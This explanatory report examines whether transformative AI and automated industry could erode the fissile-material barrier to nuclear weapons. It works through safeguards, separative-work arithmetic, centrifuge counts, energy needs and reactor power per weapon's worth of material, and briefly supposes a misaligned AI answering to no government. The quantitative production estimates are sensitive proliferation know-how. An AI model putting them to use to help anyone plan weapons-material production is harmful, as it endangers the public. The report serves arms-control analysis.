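# Could Transformative AI and Automated Industry Make Nuclear Weapons Material Easy to Produce?

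## What is the fissile material barrier, and what would dissolving it mean?

Fissile material is material that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. In practice this means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, and every nuclear weapon contains one or both. Nobody can mine either in usable form. Making them has taken costly plants, uncommon skills and years of work that other governments tend to notice, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called access to this material the main technical barrier to a state's acquiring the bomb. The fissile material barrier is the combined difficulty, cost and visibility of producing it.

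Advanced AI, robotics and automated manufacturing might lower the fissile material barrier. It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer on whether they could remove it, because the difficulty, cost and visibility of producing the material need not all fall together, or for the same people.

The world already has large stocks of fissile material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control experts, puts them at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Russia and the United States hold more than nine-tenths of the HEU, according to country figures in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. A newcomer has to steal some of this material, divert it from civil use, or make its own. Theft is prevented mainly by guards and locks, while the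 fissile material barrier applies to those who would make their own.

### Two routes to the material

Both routes start from natural uranium. Friess and colleagues explain that only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one.

The uranium route raises the share of uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a depleted remainder, called tails. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants usually separate them by their slight difference in mass, using gas centrifuges that spin uranium gas very fast. Each pass enriches the uranium only slightly, so the plant repeats the step many times. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235. Highly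 enriched uranium (HEU) starts at 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent.

The 20 per cent line is partly a convention. Friess and colleagues note that uranium enriched above 10 per cent could in theory make a practical weapon, though regulators have long drawn the line at 20. Higher enrichment mainly allows a smaller explosive.

Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90 per cent of the isotope plutonium-239. Plutonium from typical power reactor spent fuel contains only 50 to 60 per cent, but it is also usable in a weapon, even one of simple design. Any state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant therefore has some capability to produce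 weapons material.

Most of the worry about cheap production is about the centrifuge. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states could already make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help, and that the machine's properties make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. If he is right, part of the barrier was gone before modern AI arrived, and only any further weakening should be attributed to AI.

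### Why monitoring concentrates on production

The last stages of making a nuclear weapon are hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that they can take place in small laboratories or scattered sites, whereas enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, observable infrastructure.

They may also go quickly. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear sites, estimates that a state could turn HEU or plutonium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days. Material still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and uranium enriched below 20 per cent would take three to twelve. These planning estimates are meant to be pessimistic, so they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else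 it needs. Inspectors who waited until a state had HEU or plutonium metal might have little more than a week before the components were finished.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out a nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU. It includes an allowance for processing losses and differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 274.8 kg of HEU in February 2025, some months before Israeli and US airstrikes on its nuclear facilities. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, the highest level Iran had reached, it contained about 165 kg of uranium-235, or between six and seven significant quantities.

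Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. Inspectors try to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The risk of early detection is meant to deter states, and the IAEA promises credible but not absolute assurance.

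Safeguards have been weakest at undeclared sites. They largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. In a 2023 count, Hiroshima for Peace listed 72 countries where the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency was still evaluating whether 60 others had anything undeclared. Another 45 had no Additional Protocol in force, so the agency could vouch only for what they had declared.

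Some states accept much less. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) volunteer a list of facilities, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect.

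### Five parts of the barrier

A producer has to deal with separation work, feed, equipment, skill and organisation, and secrecy. AI could bear on each of them very differently.

Separation work, measured in separative work units, is the effort needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to a given level. Cheaper machines, energy and labour would lower the price of each unit but not the number of units a given job requires. The plutonium route uses irradiation in a reactor and reprocessing instead of enrichment.

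Even if its machines cost nothing, a plant would still need uranium feed, and much more of it than comes out as product. The IAEA's tables equate one significant quantity of natural uranium with 10 tonnes. Controls are lightest at the start of the supply chain. Full safeguards procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they do not cover mining and ore processing, although states with an Additional Protocol also report on their mines.

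Governments control equipment mainly by restricting exports. Two groups of exporting states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, keep lists of nuclear items that members should export only under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. These controls depend on a would-be producer having to buy something abroad, so they would not stop one whose factories could make every part at home.

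Much of the skill required is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions convey poorly, and an organisation has to bring it together. In an MIT News interview (*3 Questions*), Kemp said that the engineering had become surprisingly easy and that the remaining difficulty was knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thought that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed for internal political, bureaucratic and cultural reasons. If organisation is the main constraint, an AI system that could manage a project would matter more than one that could only explain the physics.

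Secrecy depends as much on the watchers as on the producer. A signature is any observable trace of a programme, such as emissions, buildings, purchases or messages between staff. The other four parts of the barrier all affect secrecy, since more separation work means a larger plant, more feed means more shipments, and buying foreign equipment leaves purchase records. Automation could make a programme easier or harder to hide. A plant without staff has no engineers who might talk to a foreign intelligence service, but the factories that built its machines may be conspicuous.

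A producer needs all five at once, so making one much easier may only shift the difficulty to another. For example, a cheap centrifuge is of little use without uranium.

### An adviser and an industry

"Transformative AI" comes from the philanthropic world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the funder Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it, so Karnofsky's more detailed version is the safer guide. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

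- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Transformative AI here means AI that can do most human cognitive work and so changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The condition about jobs matters most for producing fissile material.

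Allison and Herzog use "Transformative AI" more narrowly, to mean a scenario in which technologies useful to proliferators improve at a near-exponential rate and remove key constraints. Because they assume in this scenario that the barrier weakens, the scenario cannot be evidence that it will.

Even on the broader definition, an AI that advises people differs from an automated industry that does the work. An AI adviser can explain, calculate, plan and find faults, but people must still obtain the uranium, build the machines and run the plant. Such an adviser mainly affects skill and organisation, and affects feed or separation work only indirectly. Most tests of present-day models assess them as advisers. In an automated industry, robots and factories would make and operate the equipment, so equipment, cost and secrecy could all be affected.

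Sources disagree about how far transformative AI implies automated industry. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* notes that discussions of artificial general intelligence focus on cognitive abilities and leave bodies aside, but argues that this is no reason to think such a system could not act in the physical world, since people do physical work through remotely operated machines. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* goes much further, arguing that the machinery AI would need for physical work is relatively straightforward to build and that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. An "industrial explosion" is growth of this kind, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves.

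The yearly doubling is a projection based on official tables of what each industry buys from the others. It would start only once AI can both think and do physical work. Although a high score on a physics exam is good evidence of an AI's ability as an adviser, it is poor evidence that robots could build and run an enrichment plant.

### Three claims that can come apart

The claim that AI dissolves the barrier may mean any of three things. The cost claim is that producing fissile material becomes cheaper for states that could already do it. The access claim is that firms or groups that could not produce it before become able to. The secrecy claim is that it becomes possible to produce it without anyone noticing.

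The history of the centrifuge shows that low cost does not guarantee wide access. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. But a government has territory, tax revenue and the legal power to open a mine or close off a valley, so its success with a small team is weak evidence of what a company or an armed group could do.

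Access also does not imply secrecy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses GE Hitachi's investment in laser enrichment, which might have been cheaper than using centrifuges. The proliferation risk was potentially significant and very hard to evaluate, and it did not depend on the company hiding anything. One worry was that commercial success in the United States would help the technique spread.

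A state can also keep a weapons programme secret when making the material is expensive and few can do it. Iraq's extensive programme went undetected by inspectors for years. Other states produce the material openly. IPFM lists India and Pakistan among the countries that still make fissile material for military use, and lower costs would let both make more without hiding it.

If the cost claim alone were true, the number of nuclear-armed states might not change much. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons. Kemp argues in MIT News that they valued good economic and security ties more than a bomb. Cheaper enrichment would not remove those incentives, but it would let existing nuclear powers enlarge their arsenals faster. It would also make hedging cheaper, which means building up a capability under cover of a legal civil programme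 while putting off the decision to make weapons.

If the access claim is true, it would change who has to be deterred. Safeguards agreements are made with states, and a company's uranium comes under the agreement of the country where it operates, so the host government has to know about the material and declare it. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both recognised nuclear-weapon states, where inspectors visit only some of the facilities on a list the government offers. A company there would answer mainly to its own government, and a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) might not answer to any government.

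The secrecy claim matters because safeguards rely on detection. Sanctions, diplomacy and airstrikes all require somebody to know that a plant exists. If production left no usable signature, a state could prefer pursuing a weapon in secret to keeping the option open, and outsiders might learn of the programme only after it had produced the material.

If all three claims were true of the same small group, inspectors could no longer reliably detect the one stage of weapon-making that they can monitor well, and small laboratories can conceal the next stage. Governments would then have to address the motives for wanting a weapon. Kemp thought in 2014 that policy should already have shifted to those motives.

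## How much work does one weapon's worth of material take?

Separation work is the easiest of the barrier's five parts to measure. Physicists developed the measure during the Second World War. Calculating it requires only a quantity of product and three concentrations, so an outsider can check a claim about an enrichment plant without knowing anything about its machines. A comparable rule of thumb for plutonium uses reactor heat. Automation could help much more with enrichment than with plutonium.

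"One weapon's worth" here means one significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU or 8 kg of plutonium, though the amount in actual weapons varies. Round figures in Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) work out to about 5,000 to 10,000 separative work units (SWU) per weapon, depending on its type. The example below falls near the bottom of that range. Calculations without a named source are original to this report and use published formulas and capacities.

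### The formula

An enrichment plant takes in feed and sends out product and tails. No uranium appears or disappears on the way, and neither does any uranium-235, so two balances must hold:

F = P + T

F·x_f = P·x_p + T·x_t

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Combining the two gives the feed that a given product requires:

F = P × (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

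Holdren points out that this holds for any enrichment technology, provided the plant loses almost no material.

The mass balance counts uranium and leaves out effort. To measure effort, physicists give each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on its concentration:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters:

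S = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f)

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and increases without limit as a stream approaches purity in either one. Because V has no units, S is measured in kilograms. One SWU is therefore a kilogram of separative work, not an amount of energy, and the electricity needed to perform it depends on the machinery.

*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein 2009) traces the idea to an unpublished 1941 paper by Paul Dirac and a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls began with the entropy of mixing, a measure of how thoroughly two substances are mixed. When a device splits a mixture into two equal parts, slightly raising the concentration c in one and lowering it in the other, the entropy changes by an amount proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). Fuchs and Peierls divided this expression by c(1 − c) again to get 1/(c(1 − c))², and V is the function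 whose second derivative is that result.

They defended the second division in a footnote. The usual methods do the same work on every molecule, whichever isotope it contains. If one imagines the molecules in pairs, only a fraction proportional to c(1 − c) are unlike, and effort spent on the like pairs is wasted. Bernstein found this unconvincing for a centrifuge, which acts on single molecules, and admitted that he could not explain the step. The formula has nonetheless been the industry's standard measure for decades. The footnote also helps explain why starting from natural uranium takes so much work. Fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235, so nearly all the effort goes into like pairs, which need no sorting.

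### A worked example

This example assumes 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The feed is natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the tails contain 0.3 per cent.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Tails | 6,035 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,062 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,517 |

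Adding the first two values and subtracting the third gives 5,360, or about 5,400 SWU, and the feed comes to about 6 tonnes. The work is 193 SWU per kilogram of product, which is close to published figures. *No Rush to Enrich* (von Hippel and Weiner, 2019) gives about 200 for 90 per cent HEU, and Holdren gives 202 for 93 per cent. The 6 tonnes come from a mass balance alone and are well below the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity of natural uranium.

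The feed contained 43 kg of uranium-235, of which 18 kg ended up in the tails. A plant can recover more of this uranium-235 by doing more enrichment work. If the tails contain 0.2 per cent uranium-235, the same product takes about 6,300 SWU and 4.9 tonnes of feed. At 0.1 per cent, it takes about 8,100 SWU and 4.1 tonnes. Tails of 0.4 per cent reduce the work to about 4,700 SWU but raise the feed to 8 tonnes. Holdren gives 0.2 to 0.4 per cent as the usual range and explains that operators choose according to whether uranium or enrichment is more expensive.

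If automation made separation very cheap, a producer would extract more of the uranium-235 from its feed and buy less uranium. It would still need at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The separation work also grows without bound as the uranium-235 concentration in the tails approaches zero.

### Most of the work comes early

Enriching uranium to 5 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes most of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent. Holdren calculates that a plant making 93 per cent uranium has done 71 per cent of the work by the time it reaches 5 per cent.

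The ratio of atoms helps explain this. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment it has 19, and at 90 per cent it has one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent therefore removes most of the uranium-238 and leaves far less material to process.

Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes even less work. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts enrichment to 60 per cent at more than 90 per cent of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and Holdren puts it at 97 per cent. He estimates that the 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran held before the strikes of June 2025 had taken about 55,000 SWU to produce. Raising all of it to 93 per cent would have taken about 1,500 more.

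The 5,400 SWU figure therefore applies to a producer that starts from natural uranium. A state with a stock of reactor fuel starts with more than two-thirds of that work already done. For such a state, cheaper machines would speed up only the remaining work, and the controls on its existing stock would matter more.

### From work to machines

Arms-control analysts rate a centrifuge by the SWU it can produce in a year. Dividing 5,400 SWU by that capacity gives the machine-years required, which is the number of machines needed to do the work in one year or the number of years one machine would take.

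Published capacities for a single centrifuge vary by a factor of about 400. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* estimates about 0.8 SWU a year for the IR-1, Iran's most basic model, and 4 to 5 for Iran's second generation. Iran claims 10 for the later IR-6. Holdren gives 50 for a typical modern commercial machine in the United States or Europe. Von Hippel and Weiner give the highest figure, about 340, for the American AC100, which they call the world's largest gas centrifuge. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence for a commercial plant implies about 330 per machine, since it covers about 11,500 centrifuges with a total capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year.

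| Centrifuge | SWU a year | Machine-years for 5,400 SWU | Capacity from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 1 | 5,400 | Holdren; The Iran Primer |
| IR-2m and IR-4 | about 5 | 1,100 | The Iran Primer |
| IR-6 | 10 (claimed) | 540 | The Iran Primer |
| Modern commercial | 50 | 110 | Holdren |
| AC100 | about 330 | 16 | NRC; von Hippel and Weiner |

Some of these capacities are claims that no outsider has verified. Iran first said that the IR-1 produced 2 to 3 SWU a year, two to four times what it achieved in practice. The Iran Primer adds that the advanced models had not run long enough to be assessed reliably. Holdren gives a range of 6 to 10 SWU a year for Iran's newest generation. At 6 SWU, the number of IR-6 centrifuges needed would rise from 540 to about 890. At the IR-1's measured output of 0.8 SWU, the number of centrifuges in the first row would be 6,700.

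Bernstein stresses that the number of centrifuges alone does not determine how much HEU they will make, because output also depends on how the plant links them together. The totals assume that this linking wastes no work, so they are the best case. Sixteen AC100s could do enough separative work in a year, but sixteen machines on their own would not necessarily make a working plant for weapons-grade uranium.

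A 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives roughly 2,500 centrifuges as enough for 20 weapons a year, the output of the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. That is 125 centrifuges per weapon. If a weapon takes 5,400 SWU, each centrifuge would have to supply about 43 SWU a year, which fits modern commercial machines. The same output would take more than 100,000 IR-1s.

The 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity is small by industrial standards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) put the capacity of Iran's enriching centrifuges at about 43,800 SWU a year, from almost 16,900 machines. On paper, that is enough to produce eight significant quantities a year from natural uranium. Yet Holdren notes that all of Iran's installed capacity could not have fuelled its one large power reactor. Such a reactor uses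 about 146,000 SWU a year, enough for 27 significant quantities. On von Hippel and Weiner's figures, the European enrichment company Urenco had a capacity of nearly 20 million SWU a year, enough to do the work for one significant quantity in under three hours.

Because a power reactor needs much more enrichment than a weapon does, an industry able to supply even one extra reactor would also have a large weapons potential. A producer could reach the same enrichment capacity with a few excellent centrifuges or thousands of poor ones. Making thousands has so far required a large workforce and a great deal of repetitive precision manufacturing, which automated factories might make cheap even if nobody improved the centrifuge itself.

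### How much energy it takes

A common figure for modern centrifuge plants is about 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per SWU. At that rate, one significant quantity takes 270,000 kWh. Spread over a year, that is an average of about 30 kilowatts, roughly what 25 American homes draw.

Holdren uses a higher figure of 100 to 150 kWh per SWU, which gives an average of 60 to 90 kilowatts. At the $0.10 per kWh that he assumes for American industry, the electricity for one significant quantity would cost between $27,000 on the lower figure and $80,000 on the higher. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that makes enough for one bomb a year and runs on a single diesel generator, which fits either amount of power. The cheap or abundant energy that many people expect from an industrial explosion would therefore remove a cost that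 is already minor.

Physics would allow the energy to fall much further. Mixing two substances raises their entropy, and separating them again requires at least enough work to reverse the change. For each mole (a fixed number of atoms) of a mixture with concentration c, that minimum is

W = −RT [c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)]

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The example needs less than complete separation, since both the product and the tails remain mixtures. Taking the feed's figure and subtracting those of the product and tails gives a minimum of about 0.36 kWh at room temperature. The same energy would bring about four litres of water to the boil.

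*Thermodynamic resolution of Gibbs paradox* (2013) gives a similar minimum for separating natural uranium, 0.023 kWh per kilogram of the uranium-235 component, or about 0.6 kWh for 25 kg. The paper contrasts this with actual consumption of more than a million kWh and concludes that mixing entropy is no guide to the work of separation. Few physicists would accept that conclusion. The usual explanation is that real equipment uses almost all its energy on something other than separation. Bernstein points out that most of the energy a centrifuge uses keeps the machine turning, and that it would use nearly as much if the gas contained only one isotope.

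At 50 kWh per SWU, a centrifuge plant uses some 700,000 times the theoretical minimum energy. Thermodynamics sets almost no lower limit on the energy or machinery needed for separative work, although Holdren describes the work itself as something the laws of thermodynamics require. The three concentrations fix only the number of SWU. Even the SWU count depends on the assumption, which Fuchs and Peierls made, that the method treats all molecules alike. A method that acted on one isotope alone would waste less effort than their reasoning allows.

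The large gap between the energy enrichment uses today and the thermodynamic minimum is weak evidence that anyone will close it. Many industrial processes run far above their minimum for decades because nobody finds a practical alternative, and knowing the minimum doesn't show how to build one. The low minimum does rule out the reassuring argument that some law of nature will keep enrichment large and energy-intensive however good engineering becomes.

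### Plutonium has to come with heat

Making a given amount of plutonium requires a minimum amount of fission heat, and enrichment has no comparable minimum. Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* quotes a rule of thumb from Garwin and Charpak's book *Megawatts and Megatons* (2002) that a natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium-239 a day for each megawatt of fission heat. At that rate, 8 kg takes about 8,000 megawatt-days. To produce that much in a year, a reactor would need to run at 22 megawatts without a break, or at about 25 megawatts with some weeks of shutdown.

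The rule holds because each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases a fixed amount of energy and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to cause the next fission to keep the chain reaction going. Some of the others escape or are absorbed by the reactor's materials, which leaves, on average, somewhat less than one to turn a uranium-238 nucleus into plutonium. Producing a megawatt-day of heat takes the fission of about one gram of uranium, so it yields about a gram of plutonium at best. A better reactor might save a few more neutrons, but each fission releases too few for the yield to rise many times over.

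Records from actual reactors fit the rule, though several fall below it:

- The first reactor at Hanford, the American wartime plutonium site, produced 250 megawatts and about 100 kg of plutonium a year, according to Garwin and Charpak. The rule gives 91 kg.
- The first Soviet production reactor ran at up to 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and made up to 130 to 140 grams a day, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) recounts. At those powers, the yield was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 grams per megawatt-day.
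- The United States estimated that a reactor China was building in Algeria, if it reached 50 megawatts on natural uranium, could make 10 to 13 kg a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*. Continuous running under the rule would give 18 kg.

Reactors stop for refuelling and repairs, and they burn some of the plutonium they make. By the American estimate for Algeria, making 8 kg of plutonium a year would take a reactor of 31 to 40 megawatts, so 25 megawatts is on the optimistic side.

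North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon is close to that size. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives its heat output as 25 megawatts; the 5 megawatts usually quoted is its electrical output. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) puts its production at up to 6 kg of plutonium a year, which is about one weapon's worth by that source's count and three-quarters of the IAEA's significant quantity. Under the rule, producing 6 kg takes 240 days at full power. Satellite images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) show the reactor still discharging hot water in December 2025.

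The heat a reactor generates rises in proportion to the plutonium it makes. The Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* projected that a planned reactor with ten times Yongbyon's electrical capacity would make ten times as much plutonium. Robots could pour the concrete, load the fuel and run the controls, and software might reduce the days lost to shutdowns, but each fission would still release the same amount of heat, which the operator would have to remove.

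Reprocessing follows irradiation, and Holdren considers it more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal. Machines that can work where radiation keeps people out might make the chemistry easier, but they would not reduce the reactor power needed for irradiation.

### What this means for time and scale

By either route, a producer could make material faster by building a larger facility, but the requirements differ greatly. Enriching one significant quantity of uranium in a month instead of a year would take twelve times the capacity, or about 1,300 modern commercial centrifuges or 64,000 of the most basic ones. At 50 kWh per SWU, the plant would draw about 370 kilowatts. Making 8 kg of plutonium in a month would take about 270 megawatts of reactor heat, more than Hanford's first reactor produced.

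Better centrifuges shorten the time without enlarging the plant. The Iran Primer estimates that a hidden site twice the size of a professional ice hockey rink could make enough HEU for one weapon from natural uranium in four months with IR-2m centrifuges. With IR-6s, which Iran claims are about twice as powerful, the same site would take two and a half months. Plutonium producers have no equivalent option, because a more compact reactor of the same power still gives off the same amount of heat.

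These times start when the plant is running. They leave out the years spent learning to make the machines, building them and getting them to work together, which have usually been the longer part of a programme. AI and automated industry would mainly affect those years and the number of machines a producer can afford. An AI adviser might also help engineers get closer to the best case on which the 5,400 SWU figure is based.

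The two routes differ most for a producer who wants an arsenal. Making a hundred significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year would take about 540,000 SWU, or some 11,000 commercial centrifuges drawing about 3 megawatts in total. Making the same number of significant quantities of plutonium would take at least 2,200 megawatts of reactor heat, around three-quarters of the output of a large power reactor. An industry that could multiply its own factories might build 11,000 centrifuges with little difficulty, but they would also need about 600 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and at least 350 tonnes even with perfect separation.

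## What changed when enrichment became cheap?

Enriching uranium has already become much cheaper once. For decades after the Second World War, the United States relied mainly on gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they pass through a little more often. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that a plant making weapons material has to repeat the step about a thousand times, and the pumping takes an enormous amount of power. Centrifuges need far fewer steps. By 1970 they were the most economical way to enrich uranium, according to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). If cheap production were enough to spread nuclear weapons, there should be evidence of it in the decades since.

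### From diffusion to centrifuges

K-25, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest building in the world when it opened. In his 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kemp said K-25 could make only 20 weapons' worth of material a year, and that a centrifuge plant of the same capacity might fit in a high school gymnasium. The table combines his figures with power densities from *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) and the usual figures for electricity per SWU in Cold War diffusion plants and modern centrifuge plants.

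| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area for 20 weapons a year | 44 acres | about 0.6 acres |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | about 160 watts |
| Electricity per SWU | about 2,400 kWh | about 50 kWh |
| Staff | 12,000, for 20 weapons a year | a few dozen, for one weapon a year |

Electricity per SWU fell by a factor of nearly 50. This is the most reliable comparison because it measures the same work in both columns, while the others partly compare a rushed first attempt with a mature industry. The wartime plant, K-25, was probably much less efficient than its successors. It used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. At the Cold War rate of 2,400 kWh per SWU, 20 significant quantities a year would take an average of only 30 megawatts, and a third of that could not have run a large industrial city.

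The reduction in floor area depends on having good centrifuges. Kemp's gymnasium holds modern commercial machines, and matching their output with Iran's basic IR-1s at the same spacing would take more than 20 acres. The fall in staffing is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. K-25 had 600 workers for each weapon's worth of material it could make in a year, so a few dozen workers is roughly a tenfold reduction.

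Enrichment also needed less capital, and governments no longer had to spend it all at once. Kemp's chapter explains that diffusion required so much infrastructure that only countries with large nuclear programmes developed it. Centrifuge plants consist of many small, individually cheap units, so a government can start with a few and add more.

Enrichment seems to have become cheap because engineers got centrifuges to work, not because factories became cheaper. The managers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as diffusion in 1941, then dropped them in 1944 because the machines did not work well enough. Austrian and German prisoners of war in the Soviet Union solved the problem in the early 1950s. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises an article in which Kemp argues that most of the missing solutions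 dated from around 1900 and that wartime industry could have built a working machine. Wood and his co-authors, who included Kemp, had earlier given the more conventional explanation that nobody had yet perfected certain mechanical parts.

If Kemp's later account is right, the largest fall in the cost of enrichment came from a design that one laboratory had missed. AI that speeds up research could then matter as much as AI that runs factories. But research does not reliably produce such savings, and no later fall in cost has matched the one the centrifuge brought. In a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Acton recounts that the United States Enrichment Corporation abandoned the American laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. The company later decided that a rival Australian laser process was also too expensive to commercialise.

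### Market price and the cost of a small plant

Diffusion could not compete once centrifuges were available. At $0.10 per kWh, the electricity for one SWU costs about $240 by diffusion and $5 by centrifuge. American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Even at half the assumed electricity rate, a diffusion plant would spend about $120 per SWU on power alone, more than that average price.

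The market price is a poor guide to how hard enrichment is. DatacenterDynamics' *Uranium prices hit all-time high fueled by AI data center demand* cites a Financial Times report that the price had reached a record $190 per SWU, up from $56 three years earlier. Demand for reactor fuel had grown, partly because data-centre companies wanted nuclear power, but centrifuges had not become three times harder to build. Supply also depends on politics, since Russia provided 26 per cent of the separative work that American operators bought in 2025. The average price those operators paid rose only 11 per cent from $97.66 in 2024, probably because many were buying under older contracts.

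The 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity would cost about $590,000 at the 2025 average price and just over $1 million at the record price. Commercial enrichers work under government licences and sell to reactor operators, so a government that wants weapons material can't simply order the enrichment from them and has to pay for a plant.

Kemp's 2014 paper gives the best-known estimate of what such a plant would cost. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, he wrote that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year "might be had for as little as $20 million". His wording makes this a low estimate, and it covers only the plant, not the uranium or the weapon.

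If the plant can do 5,400 SWU a year, it costs about $3,700 per SWU of annual capacity. Even if it ran for ten years and cost nothing to operate, each SWU would cost $370, more than three times the 2025 market price. A commercial company would have no reason to build it, but a government that wanted a bomb might consider it a bargain.

Military plants can also tolerate worse machines than commercial ones can. Kemp says in his lecture that Japan built a large enrichment capacity and that almost all of it eventually broke. A utility needs centrifuges that last for years, but a weapons programme may need only enough working machines to produce material for a few bombs. For the same reason, laser enrichment's commercial failure does not show that it would be useless to a weapons programme.

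Governments have accepted high costs for civil enrichment too. Wood and colleagues calculate that national enrichment at three times the market price would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 10 per cent, which they describe as a small insurance premium for a secure supply. The United States gave other countries a reason to want their own supply in 1973, when it feared a shortage of enrichment capacity and briefly stopped taking orders. Countries may therefore keep their own plants even if the market price falls, and a higher price would not stop a country that wanted weapons.

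### What Kemp's 2014 study found

Kemp tried to establish when enrichment stopped being a serious technical obstacle. He told MIT News that his study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the technical requirements of the centrifuge. It included interviews with technical directors of programmes from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. His paper also cites formerly secret American and British government studies that support its conclusion.

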